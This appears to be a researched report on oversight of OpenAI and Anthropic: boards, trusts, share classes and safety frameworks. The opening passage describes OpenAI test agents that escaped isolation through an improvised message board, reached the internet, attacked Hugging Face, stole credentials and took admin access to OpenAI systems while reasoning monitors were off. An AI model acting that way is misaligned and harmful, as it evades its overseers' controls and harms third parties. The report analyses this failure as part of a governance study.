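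OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table combines the dates that Not For Private Gain collected with those Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

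| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Began using an improvised message board | Noticed it that month but didn't understand its significance |
| 26 May | Had reached the open internet by this date | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Continued their suspicious activity | Linked the activity to the cyber tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
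| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Repaired the server, which erased the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| Weekend of 11 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Didn't realise that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the models' role, five days after Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly |

The attack came more than six weeks after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It has also acknowledged that the automated monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

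Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Staff who test hacking ability expect odd behaviour, and those who noticed the message board may not have known about the internet access. But the advice of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's responders had linked the suspicious activity to the tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. The mission-only rule for safety decisions binds only OpenAI Group's directors, so it could not have affected the decision if the people who handled the June warning never passed it on to them.

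The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped either, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. The SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and it could have demanded stronger isolation or monitoring for internal tests. To do so, it would have had to examine those tests while they were running rather than wait for a finished model.

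After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. The committee doesn't appear to have published any findings of its own, and the other investigations reveal little about the directors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were studying what OpenAI's agents had done, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers therefore can't tell why staff thought the tests could continue, or whether anyone considered alerting a director.

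California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the incident on 16 November 2026. He named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta proved that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, that would be strong evidence that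 the company had broken the mission-only rule in practice.

### Who does the committee's work

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, according to techyes (2026), which covered Kolter's testimony live. Four directors who each gave the committee one day a week would together work fewer hours than one full-time employee. They would have time to question what managers showed them, but not to search test records for something managers had missed.

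Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists a head of life sciences, a head of work with civil society, a finance chief and a director of operations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of "AI resilience", which covers model safety and defences against biological threats. He understands the technology well, but his job is to run a grant programme. The nonprofit was looking for an executive director, and by September it still had no chief executive.

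At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain raises this as a concern because the settlement also makes the nonprofit responsible for supervising the company's safety work. Taylor may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't run experiments, since the question was about research. Even so, if he considered oversight a main part of the nonprofit's work, he would have had good reason to mention it.

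OpenAI Group must lend staff and other resources to the nonprofit under a contract that isn't public, so the SSC may already have help from company employees. Those employees would know the systems, but they would also own shares and depend on the managers whose work they were checking. It would be safer for the nonprofit to hire a small staff of its own.

The nonprofit could easily pay for one. In March it pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, after grants of $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost 2% of the pledge. Critics think the pledge is small, since it is less than 1% of the nonprofit's assets and private foundations must pay out 5% a year. That rule doesn't apply to the nonprofit, which is legally a public charity.

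### Paul Christiano and the two boards

The settlement required OpenAI to name a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September. Not For Private Gain wrote in its September update that OpenAI had not yet named this director, but that is now out of date.

Christiano is also a non-voting observer of OpenAI Group's board. Observers can usually attend meetings, read the board papers and ask questions, but they owe no duty to the company's shareholders. Kolter has similar rights under the settlement. The nonprofit therefore has two people who can hear managers explain a decision to the company's directors and judge it purely by the mission. If they disagree with the decision, they have to raise it with the nonprofit.

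Kolter and Christiano would be heavily outnumbered on the nonprofit's board. In July the nonprofit added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who both joined the company's board as well. With Christiano, the nonprofit has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. A majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote against their own company board.

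The July appointments also made it harder to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI Group now has eight non-employee directors, so the two-thirds rule requires six votes to dismiss him, one more than a simple majority. Any three of these directors can keep him in office. Neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote.

Several of the directors who hold both seats have other reasons to want the business to do well. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in office before Christiano's appointment have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Nubank, BNY and D'Angelo's company Quora are OpenAI customers, and Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

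These ties don't prove that anyone voted badly. A bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to want them secure. But it also wants the next model on time and at a good price, and it may not suffer much if that model helps someone attack others.

Taylor sees the charity's close ties to the company as an advantage. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes him as writing that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company", and that this will pay for more charitable work. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation answers that shared directors can't make independent decisions. She compares OpenAI with the nonprofit health insurers that became businesses in California in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards.

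Those foundations are a good model for giving away money, but unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, which has to supervise a company, they didn't have to supervise an insurer. Observers such as Kolter and Christiano are a sensible compromise because they can follow the business without helping to run it.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also wants the nonprofit to diversify its investments, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. That would protect its grants if AI share prices collapsed, and its directors would have less to lose by delaying a model. But by selling shares, the nonprofit would give up votes that help protect the directors it appoints.

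### The critics' report card and OpenAI's account

In October 2026, a year after the restructuring, critics of OpenAI released the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. They called Christiano's appointment "the bare minimum" and suspected that OpenAI had made it for publicity during the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but the motive doesn't change Christiano's powers, and someone known for worrying about AI would be an odd choice for a company that wanted a passive director.

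The critics also pointed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, about two months after the settlement. Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman all held shares in Cerebras. It matters whether directors without such shares reviewed the deal, because the settlement lets the company's board decide which interests compromise a director's independence.

The report card is less reliable on safety. Its summary says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring and dissolved four safety teams "since then". The more detailed text spreads those closures over roughly two years, so at least some of them came before the restructuring. OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" earlier, when it reworded its mission in 2024, though the tax form showing the change became public only in November 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

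The critics' most relevant example is the preparedness team, which worked on OpenAI's safety framework. Kolter was still describing the team's work in court in May 2026, and the critics say OpenAI dissolved it just before the Hugging Face attack. Kolter testified that when OpenAI closed two other groups earlier, other teams took over some of their research, and the same may have happened with the preparedness team's work. Closing such a team would be an obvious matter for the SSC to review, but whether it did is unknown.

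OpenAI judges its governance much more favourably. When it announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone*, it claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It was describing the design, before the directors had much chance to use it.

Since the attack, OpenAI has promised stronger isolation and monitoring. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo's researchers may interview. Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance.

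Outside assessors could give the SSC information that doesn't come from the company's managers. They would be most useful if the committee could choose what they examined and received their findings directly. An assessor who can speak only to people the company has picked is unlikely to hear from an engineer who disagreed with the company about when to stop testing.

### The annual mission report

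By early December 2026, OpenAI Group didn't appear to have published the first of the annual mission reports that the settlement requires. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the report is late on the most natural reading of the requirement, although OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year to publish.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report, including what OpenAI counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC has used its authority, and how the committee learned about incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. It also asks for figures on the committee's staff and funding that readers can compare from year to year. OpenAI doesn't have to answer these questions. The nonprofit scholar writing in Mint notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the good and harm the company does.

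A report that described only the nonprofit's grants would not serve the requirement's purpose, because the grants are already the most visible part of its work and would look much the same if the SSC never met.

### How to tell whether the committee is effective

An effective committee might rarely have to order a delay, because managers who know that the SSC will reject a model with incomplete tests will finish the tests before seeking its approval. A passive committee would also order few delays, since it would accept whatever managers proposed. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

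The most useful evidence would be when the SSC learned of each warning before the Hugging Face attack. If it learned in late May that agents had reached the internet, and it demanded better isolation, then it was doing its job even though the safeguards failed. If it learned this in May and did nothing, it was passive. If it first heard in July, after Hugging Face had reported the attack, the main failure was in how OpenAI passes information to its directors, though a committee with its own staff might have found out earlier.

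OpenAI's launch plans would also help show how much influence the committee has. If they showed that managers added tests or moved a date because they expected the committee to object, its influence would be larger than the two formal delays suggest. It would be smaller if those delays only confirmed dates that had already slipped.

On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI presents the pause as the company's own choice. If the SSC had insisted on it over managers' objections, that would be much better evidence of the committee's power than two delays of unknown length. It would also help to know whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before it resumes such work.

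OpenAI could publish some of this without revealing security secrets. Once a year, it could report how many models the SSC reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and whether managers agreed. Directors and managers might speak less freely if every disagreement became public, but yearly totals would not identify individual arguments. The attorneys general could see the details in private, since the settlement requires OpenAI's leaders to meet them regularly.

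The public learned of the two delays because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. California's lawsuit could produce more evidence the same way. Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October, and the nonprofit is now a defendant, so its lawyers may have to explain what the SSC knew before the attack.

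## How does Anthropic divide power between its trust, its founders and its shareholders?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the company's seven directors and have to work through them. They can't halt a model's release themselves, as a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can. Anthropic's seven founders decide most other shareholder votes, and the investors who have bought shares since the company listed on 19 November 2026 can't outvote them.

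### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could put the public ahead of profit, but only shareholders could re-elect its directors. The founders added the trust in 2023 to change that. They had in mind decisions whose consequences would, in Anthropic's words, "reach far beyond Anthropic".

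When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time.

Part of the timetable depended on fundraising. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a milestone that required the board to find that the company had raised $6 billion in total. Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024 alone, mostly from Amazon and Google. The trust's power was therefore due to grow as the company's largest investors arrived, when it would be most useful.

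### Who the trustees are

The founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that trustees now elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in the first appointments could help preserve the mission but also make people doubt the trustees' independence.

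Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, also joined that year. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits.

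The blogger thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The careers of these three trustees fit that description. They have experience running institutions and may be good at spotting a chief executive who misleads the board, but they would need expert help to decide whether a model's test results were alarming.

### Early criticism of the trust

Critics worried that shareholders could rewrite the trust. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained from the State of Delaware in late 2024 gave shareholders two ways to do so. They could win separate votes among several groups, including half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes held by other preferred shareholders. Or they could win 85% of all general votes, not counting the trust's stock and non-voting preferred stock.

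Under the 85% rule, shareholders with a little over 15% of the votes could have saved the trust by refusing. That is strong protection in normal times, but a very good takeover offer or a financial crisis might unite nearly all the shareholders. The trust was supposed to protect the public when shareholders' interests conflicted with the public's.

AI Lab Watch also thought Anthropic's public description of the trust was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these votes. The blog acknowledged that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement, which the company had not published.

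By early October 2026 the position had changed, and loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. But the trust agreement was still secret, and loops presumed that it gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might also have limited whom the trust could appoint.

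### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added the founders' special share, with no expiry date. The table gives the five classes in Anthropic's registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
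| N | Strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

At OpenAI, by contrast, the Class N shares are the ones that carry the nonprofit's power to appoint directors.

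The single Class F share's votes rise in proportion to the Class A votes. If Class A shareholders had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then doubled the number of Class A shares, it would carry about 20.08 billion. The founders can therefore sell as much stock to the public as they like without losing their majority.

Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so any four can usually decide. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus, says some decisions need a larger majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member of Founder LLC.

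Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the Class F share, outside investors voting together could have outvoted the founders in any general vote.

### The vacant seat

The trust was not using all of its power before the listing. In early October, one of its four board seats was still empty after Jay Kreps's resignation in May. The other three were held by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The rest of the board was Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected.

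That left three directors on each side. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trustees had the right to a majority but did not have one. They may have been looking carefully for the right person, and no public dispute arose in which the missing vote would have mattered. Still, filling four board seats is the trustees' main power, and they should be able to keep those seats filled.

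### Who can override the trust

The founders can't use their 50.1% to choose or remove the trust's directors, and they can't override the trust alone. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can override it together. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

Employees' Class E shares give them a say that doesn't depend on how much stock they own. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) relays a report that employees would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says their votes cover specified protections.

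In 2024, critics feared that investors would override the trust. The new structure gives the power to override it to the founders and employees instead. Employees could stop the founders from removing an inconvenient trust, which protects it if many employees joined for the mission. But they also work for the founders, and many own shares whose value could fall if the trustees slowed the company down.

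### What happens when most founders have left

If fewer than three founders are eligible for 90 days in a row, Anthropic waits another 450 days, making about 18 months in total, and then takes back the founders' special share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Founder LLC, which holds the share, could also lose it earlier, for example if the LLC dissolved.

Before that point, control could become concentrated in a few founders. Each remaining founder has one vote, so if four of the seven left, two of the other three could decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. The founders' special vote could last for decades, far longer than the seven years the Council of Institutional Investors recommends.

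Once the Class F share is gone, the trust will still choose a majority of the board, while Class A shareholders will elect the other directors and decide general matters. thezvi therefore expects the trust to run the company in the end, though its members have no authority over daily management or strategy.

KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. With seven directors, shareholders would vote on two or three seats a year. This would matter most if the trust had lost its power, because a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win a majority. Even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

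### Case 1: shareholders object to a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur attack a hospital's network, and Amodei delays the model's release for six months with the board's support. The company then misses its revenue target, and its share price falls by 20%. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a revenue miss like this.

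Public shareholders could ask for a vote on releasing the model sooner, or oppose the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. If four founders supported the delay, the shareholders would lose. A resolution that won every Class A vote, including the founders' own, would still get only 49.9%. According to Protos, Anthropic warns that buyers of Class A shares can't swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

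The shareholders would have a better chance if the founders couldn't agree. The Class F votes would then generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. If 60% of Class A votes backed an earlier release, 60% of the founders' votes would count for it too, and the resolution would pass. Seven founders voting yes or no would normally produce a majority, but they could deadlock if one abstained or had left.

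Even if the founders were deadlocked, shareholders could replace only three directors. The four directors the trust elects could keep the delay in place, and shareholders cannot vote to remove them. A rival that bought every Class A share could not remove them either.

Amazon and Google could raise the delay when they next negotiate a computing contract. Other unhappy investors could sell their shares or try to sue. They could also appeal to the trustees, since Anthropic designed the trust to balance the public's interests with stockholders'. The trustees might agree if the delay seemed pointless.

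The founders would lose money too. Each has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 20% fall from that price would cost each founder about $4 billion. But Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so each would personally lose closer to $800 million. Outside shareholders can't end the delay, but it lasts only while the company's managers and directors want it.

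A disagreement between managers and trustees would be harder to settle. If Amodei wanted to release the model and the trustees didn't, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they had elected to overrule him, and could replace any who refused. They would probably approach Narasimhan and Liddell first, because those two make up the board's safety and risk committee.

The trustees would also have to find out in time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on a decision like this. The charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which probably means handing over the model itself rather than selling access to it. If managers thought a release was routine, customers might be using the model before the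 trustees heard of any dispute.

### Case 2: the trustees want a new chief executive

During the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to Time, but much of it could happen under the rules in force since the listing.

If the trustees conclude that Amodei has misled the board about safety tests, they can't dismiss him, but they can take their evidence to the four directors they elect. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors, assuming the board decides by ordinary majority.

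If one of the four sides with Amodei, the attempt fails by four votes to three. The trustees can then remove that director and elect another, and neither the founders nor the public shareholders can stop them. If one of the trust's seats were empty, as in October, the board might split three to three. Amodei would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job, so he shouldn't be able to break the tie. But the trustees would be foolish to begin such a dispute before filling the seat.

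Amodei could lose his job and remain a director, because the founders' share largely determines who holds his seat. Business Standard relays a report that the founders' control depends on at least three of them keeping a minimum number of shares. If that is the only condition, dismissal wouldn't affect his eligibility to vote in Founder LLC either.

The other founders would then have to decide whether to accept the dismissal. They couldn't reverse it at a shareholders' meeting, since the board appoints the chief executive. They could ask the employees to help them override the trust, or threaten to leave with much of the staff. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could afford to hire them, and Microsoft made such an offer to OpenAI's employees.

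The structure's most serious weakness is that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they would probably be the people most upset if it brought about Amodei's dismissal. If Anthropic's employees reacted as OpenAI's did in 2023, the trustees could lose both the dispute over his dismissal and their formal power.

The trustees would have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. They would need to convince four directors who know the company, two of whom have run large businesses, so they would be less likely to act on thin evidence. The directors could prepare a successor and explain the decision to staff. Some founders might agree with it, although all seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI. But the extra steps would give Amodei more time to organise against the trustees.

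### Anthropic's warnings to investors

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warns investors that, because of its structure, it may make decisions that hurt them financially, even in the long run, and lower the value of Class A shares. Companies often defend an expensive decision by saying it will pay off eventually, so it is unusual for Anthropic to warn that some of its decisions may never do so.

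Elsewhere in the filing, the company is more optimistic and describes a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". The warning and the trust matter mainly when safety and revenue conflict, and Anthropic doesn't tell investors how much revenue it would give up for safety.

It also warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic says no other public company provides a direct precedent.

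### Mission control or founder control?

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that investors who want a faster release cannot vote to force one, as the first case shows. But the founders are equally protected from investors who want more caution. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, but the company resisted. If Anthropic's founders became careless, its shareholders could be just as powerless to stop them.

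Sceptics see Anthropic as a conventional founder-controlled company with an unusual trust attached. thezvi expects the founders to run it more or less indefinitely. Protos complains that public shareholders must take it on faith that the seven founders are, in Anthropic's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Anthropic is only partly comparable to other founder-controlled companies. Elon Musk can replace most of SpaceX's board on his own, whereas Amodei needs three other founders to win a shareholder vote and has no control over four of the board's seats. However, seven founders who nearly always agree would have much the same effect as one controlling owner, unless a serious disagreement divided them.

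It is unknown whether the trust would stand up to the founders. It has used its power to elect directors, but no public record shows it forcing a decision on unwilling founders. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter discuss this risk in a paper named after Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board lost its fight with Unilever. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever put guardians of a mission above investors in a for-profit structure. Of the other two, one failed badly and one has already had a severe crisis.

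That count uses a narrow definition that leaves out the Danish companies controlled by foundations. But those foundations usually own much of the business, while Anthropic's trustees have no ownership stake in Anthropic, so Ben & Jerry's may be the closer comparison. The trustees are still in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because they can replace a majority of Anthropic's directors.

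### How the two designs compare

The table compares Anthropic after its listing with OpenAI in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer | A charity with 11 directors | A trust designed for five trustees |
| Directors the overseer appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Overseer's financial stake | 26% of the shares in October 2025, and a warrant | None |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of the charity's directors sit on both boards | Trustees are independent of management |
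| Power to halt a release | Direct, through the charity's Safety and Security Committee | Only through the directors the trust elects |
| Directors' duty on safety decisions | To consider the mission alone | To balance the mission, shareholders and others affected |
| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive | Six of the eight non-employee directors | Four of seven, if the board decides by ordinary majority |

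OpenAI's charity has stronger powers than Anthropic's trust, particularly over safety. Its committee could forbid the release of a dangerous model, even a day beforehand, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade four directors to stop it. Anthropic could close part of this gap by letting its trust halt a release directly.

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company they oversee than the directors of OpenAI's charity are. The trustees gain nothing when Anthropic grows, and they could replace its directors without voting to remove themselves. Most of the charity's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board, so they would be judging a board they belong to.

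## Do companies with different structures keep different safety commitments?

Oversight by a charity or a trust did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from retreating from an important safety promise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by June 2026 both had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own when their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no such oversight, had done the same. This doesn't fit the prediction that such oversight makes an AI developer more careful. xAI, which also lacks such oversight, had no procedure connecting dangerous test results to its release decisions, so it had little to withdraw.

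Developers make these commitments in safety frameworks, their published rules on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Most of these rules began as voluntary commitments, and a company can usually change rules it wrote itself.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

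Anthropic kept or added other commitments. The Institute still rates its framework the most detailed in the industry, and credits Anthropic with naming an executive responsible for the policy and arranging outside reviews of its risk reports. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to tell outsiders a good deal about its risks but commits less firmly to what it will do.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help an amateur attack a hospital, and its safeguards need another six months. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic can wait and stay ahead, and the new policy still favours waiting. If the rival is one month behind, Anthropic may carry on. A rival with the same policy may carry on too, since it has no lead. So neither company has to pause when the race is closest, which is when both are most tempted to rush their tests. The Institute's reviewers worried that conditional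 promises like this encourage a race to the bottom.

The change is defensible because a pause protects the public only until a less careful rival catches up. That reason could have persuaded directors who cared only about the mission, but directors who cared only about revenue would also have approved the new policy, so the decision is weak evidence of which motive prevailed.

Anthropic's behaviour when it is ahead would be more informative, and it probably was ahead in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Anthropic released its Mythos model that month only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Future of Life Institute called this ability unprecedented. Anthropic therefore gave up some sales of its strongest product, as we would expect under its new policy,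 though selling a powerful hacking tool to everyone could also have been very bad for business.

No public record shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) asked for the February change or objected to it. The trustees may have discussed it privately with the directors they elect.

### The frameworks at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover models that manipulate people, models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and models it uses only internally. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. Meta likewise described its risks in more detail while weakening its commitment to pause. The two mission-bound companies and the two ordinary corporations had all moved in the same direction within a fairly short time.

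The companies differ more in who can enforce the promises that remain. The Institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI hasn't said who decides. At OpenAI, managers can overrule the internal group that assesses risks, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is outside management, still has a clear right to halt a release. Even so, OpenAI's structure didn't stop the company from loosening its promises.

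Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues that companies' voluntary safety rules began to weaken before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls the second document a watered-down version of the first. The table gives the main differences that Not For Private Gain found.

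| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability | OpenAI will stop developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will work with them on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such role |
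| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the second framework, so it has accepted legal liability for the smaller set of promises. This may be innocent, since lawyers have good reason to promise a regulator only what they are certain the company can deliver, and OpenAI has kept the stricter framework in effect. The important question is whether OpenAI will follow that framework when doing so becomes expensive.

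In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cyber operations, and it paused some training and evaluation. This counts in favour of the Preparedness Framework, because managers paused profitable work when a model approached a threshold they had set in advance.

But OpenAI had put off specifying the safeguards a critical model would need, and had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. It then classified Astra as critical without having made the update. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. These measures may have been good, but a company that chooses its safeguards after it has built the model, with customers waiting, is under much more pressure to decide that they are sufficient.

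The framework was out of date in other ways too. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old. It didn't mention that OpenAI now consisted of a charity and a company, or that the SSC had the power to halt a release. On 18 August OpenAI promised a revision that would take account of Astra and its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticised the April 2025 framework for letting OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI adopted that version while its nonprofit still had full control of the business, and published the narrower framework after the restructuring had reduced the nonprofit's powers. Nonprofit control, whether full or reduced, evidently didn't stop OpenAI from giving itself more discretion over its safety commitments.

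### The missing word in OpenAI's mission

In its annual US tax forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it said its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

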